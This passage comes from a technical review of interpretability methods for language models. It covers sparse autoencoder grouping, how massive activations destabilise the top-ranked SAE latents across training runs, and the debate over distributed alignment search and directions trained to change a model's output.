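In all these tests, however, the concepts were mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. In a language model, many concepts are active at once, and the distance to a prototype depends on all of them. Hindupur and colleagues also acknowledge that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised. SpaDE doesn't capture a whole circle in one unit either, because its prototypes sit at different points along the circle. When Mueller and colleagues tested SpaDE on labelled sentences, each concept still depended on many latents.

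### Choosing the dimension of a group

SASA can hold a circle in one unit, but all its groups must have the same width r, chosen before training. On GPT-2 with 12,288 directions and 30 active numbers, groups of two had less first-letter absorption than groups of six (7.7% against 14.9%) but more family absorption (19.3% against 7.9%). The best width therefore depends on the concept. For the same number of active numbers, wider groups also mean fewer active groups.

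The nuclear norm penalty is meant to shrink groups that use too many dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on artificial features with 1 to 8 dimensions, using groups of 10, and counted how many dimensions accounted for 90% of a group's strength. For eight-dimensional features, the count was 7.9 with the penalty and 8.1 without it. For one-dimensional features, the penalty reduced the count only from 7.1 to 4.2. The dimension of a trained group is therefore a poor guide to the dimension of the concept, even in this simple case.

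Another option is to train an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterwards, which allows groups of any size. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that latents for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. They instead fit a model of which latents are active together,

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

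where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The term h_i accounts for how often a latent is active, and J_ij for how strongly two latents attract or exclude each other once the rest are taken into account. Both strong attraction and strong exclusion can indicate a shared concept, since latents for different days exclude each other. On nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, this separated the concepts clearly, while similarity of direction did not. Nine latents, chosen with labels, are a small test, and Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping unreliable because many latents respond to more than one concept.

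Without labels, it is hard to tell whether a group of latents represents one concept. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how hard they were to divide into simpler parts. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but the researchers couldn't tell whether other high-ranking groups were concepts they had failed to recognise. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary, one group of six directions responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. An attribution to this group may be right for time in general, but it doesn't show whether the model used the weekday or the season.

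## A dominant activation direction split differently in each training run

Concepts such as the days of the week can take up many latents because they have more than one dimension. An SAE can also use dozens of latents for a single direction if the activity along it is much stronger than everything else in the layer. These latents differ from one training run to the next, yet they can rank as the most important in the dictionary.

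### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values at a few positions in the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, a middle layer's activation vectors for a short sentence contain about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. They lie in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median of all the numbers is 0.2. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token.

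These values are nearly the same for every text. When Sun and colleagues set the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead did not change the accuracy. The model therefore depends on these values, even though they contain almost no information about the text.

Massive activations seem to help attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, even if none of them is useful. Massive activations attract this weight to tokens such as the first one, where it has little effect. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to the normalisation before each block, which shrinks the other coordinates of these tokens so much that their vectors become almost identical. *A Single Layer to Explain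 Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the direction of such a vector also stays the same across texts and through the middle layers.

Rare values of this size can dominate a layer's variance. Suppose one token in 100 has a component of 1,000 along a direction v and the others have 0. The variance along v is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If all other directions together have a variance of 400, v accounts for 96% of the total, and the first principal component (PC1) is almost the same direction as v.

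Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a similar result for activations without the mean subtracted. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others line up with the first. The squared length along the strongest direction is then at least

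M + αR.

If M is nine times R, at least 90% of the total lies along one direction, whatever the other tokens are. In Llama 3 8B, removing the MLP output that creates the massive activation at the first token stopped the middle layers from concentrating their activity in one direction.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance PC1 accounted for in the middle layers of ten models. The share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

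### Two latents for one direction

Suppose the activation vector has length 10 and points along v. One latent along v with an activation of 10 reproduces it. So do two latents at 60 degrees on opposite sides of v, each with an activation of 10. Each contributes 10 × cos 60° = 5 along v and 10 × sin 60° = 8.66 perpendicular to v. The perpendicular parts cancel, and the parts along v add up to 10.

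Ablating one of these latents removes 5 along v from the reconstruction and adds a sideways error of 8.66. The total error has length 10, the same as when both are ablated, but ablating both leaves no sideways error. Ablating only one creates a state that the network never produced. If later layers respond to the sideways direction, the network's loss rises sharply and the latent looks important, even though the original signal had no sideways component. As with attributions that cancel, examining only one latent of the pair is misleading.

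The error grows with the angle. At 80 degrees, each latent needs an activation of 28.8, and ablating one leaves a sideways error of 28.4, almost three times the signal.

The signal does not determine which way the latents tilt. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many Top-K SAEs reconstruct an isolated direction perfectly. If two runs both use latents at 60 degrees to that direction, but their sideways tilts are perpendicular to each other, the cosine similarity between a latent from one run and its best match in the other is 0.25. The latents would count as different in a comparison even though both runs represent the same direction.

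A Top-K SAE limits only the number of active latents, so within that limit, training does not penalize it for using two latents instead of one. A penalty on the sum of activations would be lower for the single latent, where the sum is 10, than for the two latents, where it is 20. Although this penalty encourages splitting and absorption, it should help here.

### The most important latents recur least

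Some disagreement between training runs is normal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent to a unique counterpart in the other SAE, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both methods gave the same match and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents occurred in only one.

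Automatic descriptions fitted many of the unshared latents well, so a latent can be meaningful even if it doesn't recur in other training runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

Delisle and Tan tested whether the latents that matter most to the model recur most often across SAE training runs. They used GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama 3.1 models, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Gemma 2 models. They usually trained five Top-K SAEs per model, with 64 active latents and four times as many latents in total as the layer has dimensions. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the model's next-token prediction loss rose. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with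 some decoder direction in the other run.

In seven of the ten models, the 50 most important latents recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole. The table gives percentages for six models.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | All latents shared | Top 50 shared | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.96 | 33.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 99.56 | 14.1 |
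| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 99.17 | 25.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7 | 62.4 | 4.0 | 98.72 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 95.33 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 93.33 | 21.7 |

In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, whereas about 27 would be expected to have none if the 50 were picked at random. The problem is confined to the top of the ranking, since 60% of the 300 most important latents recurred.

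Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, seem to find the opposite. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 and compared latents that recur in almost every run with latents that recur in almost none. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage than removing the stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. But they removed random samples from dictionaries of 16,384 latents, and those samples could easily have included few of the latents responsible for the inversion. Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence across all latents (0.11 to 0.19). Gerasimov and colleagues add that the unstable latents of different runs span similar subspaces, so the runs seem to divide the same region in different ways.

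### The latents that share PC1

Delisle and Tan grouped latents by alignment, the squared cosine between a latent's decoder direction and PC1, to find which ones cause the inversion. Latents nearly perpendicular to PC1 recurred at the normal rate. Five of the ten dictionaries also had one or two latents within about 39 degrees of PC1, and these recurred in every run. The latents in between, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, were up to 80 or 84 degrees from PC1, depending on the model, and recurred at most 2.6% of the time.

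The models had between 38 and 106 tiles each. Tiles made up about 1% of the latents in use, but their share of the total importance was 2 to 66 times their share of the latents. The two lowest multiples came from the Gemma models. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1.

In the worked example, the damage comes mainly from the sideways parts. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 latent's contribution, which leaves the reconstruction along PC1 intact. This reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, and 71 to 107% across nine models.

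The result rules out the loss of PC1 as the main cause of the damage, but it doesn't prove that the parts of the latents outside PC1 cancel. An ordinary latent lies almost entirely outside PC1, so removing that part removes nearly the whole latent. Indeed, the highest figure, 107%, came from Gemma-2-9B, where most of the top latents are ordinary ones that recur.

A more direct test adds up the squared lengths of the sideways parts and divides the total by the squared length of their sum. The ratio is about 1 if nothing cancels, and it was 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups of latents. For latents with unusually high alignment to PC1, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen, which is strong evidence that their sideways parts cancel.

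Removing many latents at once gives similar evidence in some models. In GPT-2, removing 455 aligned latents together raised the loss by 2.39 nats, about half the 4.83-nat sum of the top 50 latents' separate effects. The Pythia models showed a similar gap. In Qwen, removing 141 latents together raised the loss by more than the sum of the top 50's separate effects, mostly because it also removed the PC1 signal, which the model depends on.

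The proof that many solutions are equally good applies only to a direction in isolation. In a full dictionary, the tiles must also fit the other latents. When Delisle and Tan retrained only the aligned latents from 40 random starts across eight models, none came within 1% of the original reconstruction error. Different runs probably learn different tiles partly because the rest of the dictionary differs.

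Other common scores have the same problem. With gradient times activation, 12.5% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred and none of Qwen's did. With integrated gradients, the figures were 7% and 0%. Replacing a latent's activation with its average instead of zero didn't help.

Replacing each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same latent did help in some models. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose to 83% in GPT-2 and 96.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 52% in Qwen. A likely reason is that massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama occur mainly at the first token and hardly vary there, so the replacement values are close to the originals and preserve the cancellation.

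### Error hidden by the variance explained

PC1 also makes the usual measure of reconstruction quality misleading. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is

U = w U_PC1 + (1 − w) U_outside,

where U_PC1 and U_outside are the unexplained shares along PC1 and outside it. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and U is about (1 − w) U_outside. In Qwen, only 0.11% of the variance lies outside PC1. Leaving 33% of that unexplained adds just 0.04% to the total, so the SAE appears to explain 99.96%.

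This matters because nearly all information about the text lies outside PC1. Probes for sentiment, news topics and emotions trained on Qwen's activation vectors were 86% accurate on average with or without PC1, and 39% accurate with PC1 alone.

The effect varies among published SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 3, the unexplained share outside PC1 was typically about twice the reported share. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which normalise each activation vector first, it was typically only 3% higher. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs trained without extreme activation vectors, it was typically about 99 times the reported share on all tokens, but only about 1.03 times in the early and middle layers when Delisle and Tan left out the extreme 0.8% of tokens.

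### Four remedies

The most thorough remedy is to remove PC1 before training. Delisle and Tan subtract each activation vector's component along PC1, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction before the model uses it. In the models with the inversion, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. The extra loss from running the model on reconstructions fell by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% in the others.

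Part of this gain comes from storing an extra number, the PC1 component, alongside the 64 active latents. With 63 active latents to compensate, GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept 68 to 80% of the improvement in reconstruction, and Qwen kept 99%. The method also requires retraining the SAE, which then no longer describes PC1. This hardly matters in GPT-2, where replacing the PC1 component with its average for each position left the loss almost unchanged. In Qwen, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so PC1 carries more than positional information there.

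The second remedy is a Top-K SAE with an added penalty on the sum of activations. The GPT-2 results show how it compares with the others. The starting values differ because they come from separate experiments.

| Remedy | Top 50 shared | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Train without PC1 | 5.5% → 73.0% | 14.1% → 13.7% |
| Penalise activations | 6.4% → 94.9% | 13.9% → 13.9% |
| Exclude aligned latents from the ranking | 5.5% → 77.5% | 14.1%, unchanged |
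| Start one latent on PC1 | 5.5% → 68.0% | 14.9% → 16.5% |

The penalty looks best here, but it is fragile. In another GPT-2 experiment with ten runs, a penalty of the same nominal strength, 0.3, left an average of 0.05 latents active, and the SAE explained nothing outside PC1. The penalty also raised the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to about 1,300 per run, whereas the simple example predicts that one aligned latent would replace the tiles. These partly aligned latents recurred 72% of the time, up from 3%, and their sideways parts became similar across runs, so the penalty evidently makes the division of PC1 reproducible but doesn't end it.

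Excluding aligned latents from the ranking is the easiest remedy because it needs no retraining. Delisle and Tan exclude every latent with an alignment of 0.01 or more, which is 0.7 to 3.9% of the latents in use. Of the 50 most important remaining latents, 77.5 to 96% recurred. The SAE doesn't change, so its hidden error remains. The rule would also exclude a genuine concept whose direction lies within 84 degrees of PC1, as well as the few closely aligned latents that recur in every run.

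Starting one latent on PC1 and then training as usual reduced the median number of tiles in GPT-2 from 65 to 1. But the error outside PC1 rose by about a tenth, and the number of latents in use fell from 2,864 to 2,106. Holding the latent fixed on PC1 increased the error further.

A latent that recurs in every run can still be useless, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected rankings help with steering. They chose five latents from each ranking's top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit counted as a success if the model switched between "is" and "are", and if copying from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not change its choice. With the original top 50, no edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Excluding aligned latents raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and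 4% respectively, and training without PC1 gave similar rates. In Gemma-2-2B, about 64% of edits succeeded with every ranking.

For an existing dictionary, excluding aligned latents is a sensible first step. For a new one, training without PC1 has the best evidence across models. PC1 is less of a concern for researchers who use labels to select latents. On four text classification tasks, probes on 20 latents selected with labels were about equally accurate whether the SAE was trained with or without PC1.

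### Where the problem occurs

The inversion depends on how dominant PC1 is. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents recurred without any correction. In the Gemma models, the inversion appears when latents are ranked by gradient times activation, though seemingly not when they are ranked by ablation. With gradient times activation, only 45.5% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 58% of all latents in each model. Training without PC1 raised the top-50 figures to 63% and 46.5%, so PC1 probably explains only part of the inversion in these models.

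The results also depend on which tokens the researcher includes. Without the first position, PC1's share of the variance falls from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but stays at 99.7% in Qwen. Using the same dictionaries but ranking GPT-2's latents only by their effect on later positions raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 5.5% to 70%. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to at most 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common. When they evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% in passages of 128 tokens and 33% in passages of 2,049. Their main results may therefore overstate the problem for SAEs trained on long texts, at least in models whose massive activations occur mostly near the start.

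BatchTopK SAEs and one version of JumpReLU showed the same inversion, but ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations did not. For the ReLU SAEs, 95 to 100% of the top 50 recurred in every model tested. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that such SAEs agree more between runs than Top-K SAEs do.

Removing PC1 before training did not resolve the general disagreement between Top-K dictionaries. Only 44 to 68% of all latents recurred, about the same share as before. Longer training and fewer active latents can help. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. It also uses six statistics from a single run to predict which latents will recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, this method ranks the stable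 one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when using only how often each latent is active.

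## Directions trained to change the output

Even with a corrected ranking, steering with GPT-2's most important latents rarely worked. To control the output, a researcher can instead train a direction so that copying the activity along it from one input to another changes the output as if the concept had changed. This seems the most direct answer to misalignment, because the direction doesn't have to match any coordinate. Choosing a basis by relevance also takes the output into account, but it uses only scores, not interventions.

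### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). For a single concept, it has these steps:

1. Write a simple program that solves the task and has a variable for the concept, such as the sentiment of a review.
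2. Choose a place in the network and the number k of dimensions that the concept may occupy there.
3. Collect pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, use the program to find the right answer y for the base if the variable had its value from the source.
4. Run the network on both inputs and replace the base's activation vector h_b with h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), where h_s is the source's activation vector and the k columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1. This copies the source's values along those directions and leaves the rest of h_b unchanged.
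5. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust P by gradient descent to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −Σ log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the patched network gives to y and the sum runs over the pairs.
6. Report the share of pairs for which the patched network answers y. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns k.

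A small example shows why the rotation matters. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates them by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Copying the first hidden value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) raises the sum only from 0.60 to 1.54, so the output stays "false". If that value represented the first input, the output would have become "true". Undoing the rotation before copying the first coordinate gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true".

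DAS also worked on trained networks. One received two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. DAS found one subspace for whether the first pair matched and another for the second, with up to 100% accuracy. Alignments with groups of neurons reached at most 73%, and guessing gives 50%. These figures come from the training pairs, so they don't test whether the subspaces generalise.

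A subspace can also be given the wrong name even when it scores perfectly. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, a subspace for "the first word implies the second" (as "taxi" implies "car") scored 100%. But a second search inside this subspace found representations of the individual words, with an accuracy of 97 to 98%, so the subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them.

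Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks, which performed at chance. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the accuracy, which they take as a sign that it can't construct new behaviour from random structure. But the accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A search through enough dimensions can therefore find directions that produce the desired output in a network that never learned the task.

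### A direction made of two unrelated parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show that changing a direction can have the expected effect on the output even if the network does not normally use that direction to compute it. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is 0 for every input.

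The table shows what happens when different parts of h are copied from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 1.

| Copied part | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 4) | 4 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (4, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2.5, 1.5, 1) | 4 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2.5, −1.5, 1) | −2 |

Copying both h₁ and h₂ doesn't change the output, but copying only the diagonal direction halfway between them changes it as much as copying h₃ does. The two runs differ by 3 in h₁, so they also differ along the diagonal. Copying the diagonal component therefore changes h₂, which affects the output. Copying the component along the perpendicular direction in the same plane has the opposite effect, so the two effects cancel when h₁ and h₂ are copied together.

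Makelov and colleagues call the first part of such a direction disconnected, because changing it never changes the output. They call the second part dormant, because the inputs don't vary along it, although changing it would change the output. If a direction of length 1 contains a times the disconnected part and b times the dormant part, the distance moved along the direction is proportional to a, and the change along the dormant part is proportional to ab. This product is largest when a and b are equal, so training for a large effect favours an even mixture.

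They looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small. If a text mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this information to select the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to play no significant role. They used DAS to train two directions for the position of the names, one in the hidden activations of this MLP block and one in the residual stream after layer 8.

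The MLP block compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected from the block's output. One check removes the disconnected part of the trained direction and patches along the remainder. A similar effect to patching along the whole direction is evidence against the illusion. A second check compares how much the inputs vary along each part. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything that follows, so the first check instead removes the part that three of the later heads don't read.

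The table gives the average reduction in the log odds of the correct name over the repeated name. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that the model tends to prefer the repeated name.

| Patch | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
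| Without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and copying all the hidden values slightly strengthened the correct answer. The sentences also differed much more along the disconnected part than along the remainder. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the effect. Makelov and colleagues also found directions with a strong effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so such a direction needn't reflect anything the block has learned. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks.

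Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP matrix, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the edit lost almost all of its effect. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

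### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. Their main technical argument is that h₃, which carries x in the tiny network, fails the first check. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so the direction of h₃ splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder, without rescaling it, retains only 20% of the effect.

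This objection is correct, but it understates the problem. By the same calculation, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 retains 40%, so it ranks above h₃ on the check. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 doesn't help, because the remainder then becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 for both directions and has the full effect in both cases. Wu and colleagues are therefore mistaken in claiming that rescaling would make h₃ look even worse. In this network, the check doesn't distinguish the two directions.

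Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction in their tiny network is artificial, since a rotation of the hidden layer gives (1, 1, 0)/√2 the role of h₃. They argue that real networks are different because a comparable rotation would mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. This is reasonable, but it assumes those components are the right units for an explanation.

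The GPT-2 result doesn't depend only on the disputed check, because patching the whole MLP block also failed to reproduce the effect. Wu and colleagues object that a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers hasn't captured anything relevant. They add that the log odds can halve without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% would lower this to between 6 and 7 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction, even if it rarely changes the answer.

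Their results also show that a component can matter without flipping answers by itself. When they trained a direction in any single attention head of layer 8, accuracy was 0%. But when they trained on all the heads except one, accuracy fell most if they left out head 6 or head 10. This agrees with earlier evidence that these heads pass on the position of the names.

Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one answer, so it is weak evidence of how the model stores facts in general. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness.

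Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names and reached an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They conclude, as the other side does, that the MLP activations hold hardly any information about the position of the names. The two sides disagree about how to interpret an effect that a trained direction produces in such activations.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

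*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures how much of such an effect the network itself produces. It uses whole-state patching as the reference, which copies the entire activation vector from the same place in the source. This involves no training, so it can't add anything that the network didn't compute.

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two activation vectors, and let w be the gradient of the output at that place. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the activation vector by (d·Δ)d, so to first order it changes the output by

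e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

This is the formula for gradient times activation in rotated coordinates, with Δ in place of the activation vector. The effects of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of whole-state patching. Patching one direction therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole state exactly when the effects of the remaining directions add up to a negative number.

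Suppose the concept changes the activation vector by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient of the output is w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does patching along the concept direction. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the concept direction because it also moves the activation vector by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the concept does not change. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and the new gradient changes the output by 0.5. In this case, the first coordinate is disconnected because it does not affect the output, and the second is dormant because it affects the output but does not change with the concept.

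As with gradient times activation, the largest possible ratio of one direction's effect to the whole grows with the angle θ between the two vectors. Below 90 degrees it is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, across tasks with two possible answers. The ratio at that angle is 3.3.

DAS with cross-entropy tends to find such directions. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer approaches 1, so training favours directions with a larger effect than the source input produces. Fitting a probe or computing a difference of means doesn't favour larger effects in this way, because neither method uses the effect of an intervention.

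On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the benchmark's code that affects 19 of its 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. CausalGym also reports each method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On this measure, DAS was typically no better than whole-state patching at seven of nine model sizes.

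The best-known single example is weaker evidence. Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b achieved 109.8% of the effect of patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85 to 137%. The range included 100% in six of seven models and was entirely below 100% in the seventh. The published figure alone is therefore not reliable evidence that patching the direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

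### Changing only the objective

The test across models is much more convincing. Tanyel and Ayvaz used fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and up to 90 tasks for each model. Of the combinations of model and task, 1,168 had enough data. They trained directions in the last activation vector before the output. Copying that entire vector has the same effect as replacing the whole input, so the total effect of the input is a natural standard of comparison.

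When trained with cross-entropy, the direction had an effect larger than the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. For a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction changed the log odds of "terrible" over "great" 3.0 times as much as replacing the positive review with a negative one did.

They then changed only the objective, keeping the same networks, examples and starting directions. Training with a squared error that targeted each pair's total effect gave effects a median of 3.0% away from it, which is expected because the objective targets that value directly. An objective that matches all the next-token probabilities of the source run gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect. The comparison therefore shows that most of the excess came from the objective.

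They also ruled out the simpler explanation that whole-state patching looks weak because a second feature changes along with the concept and pushes the output back. For example, CausalGym's pairs for subject-verb agreement change the noun as well as its number. On new pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases, by about as much as before.

Testing on held-out examples often doesn't reveal the excess either, because the excess can generalise to them. On new prompts for one set of factual tasks, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where at least one single direction clearly could. But the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences.

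Inside the network, a word at one layer usually passes on only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz instead compared DAS with whole-state patching. They did this at 18,221 places in six smaller models, where a place is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

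Much of the excess inside the network involves attention. In the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", patching the whole activation vector at "cherished" in layer 10 gives 0.09 times the total effect, while patching the trained direction gives 0.86 times. Patching the direction increases the last word's attention to "cherished", which patching the whole vector hardly changes. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removes nearly all of the excess at this word. Across all places, it removes 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of patching the whole vector.

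Training a direction with a squared error toward the total effect doesn't solve the problem here, because that target is too high for most places. The resulting direction's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by nearly as much as with cross-entropy. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, the direction's effect ended up close to it. The untrained difference of means also came close on most tasks, which is another reason for a researcher with labelled reviews to try it first.

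### A check for trained directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports the effect of a trained direction compare it with whole-state patching in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with its uncertainty. Inside the network, use the larger of two values: the effect of patching the place alone, and the effect it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence. Choose between them on the training pairs.
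2. Divide the trained direction's effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the trained direction has an effect but the reference isn't clearly above zero, don't conclude that the network uses this place for the concept.

In every case, they also recommend repeating the patch with the attention weights held fixed. For the film review, the check gives these results, with effects as multiples of the total effect:

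| Place | Trained direction | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| Before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

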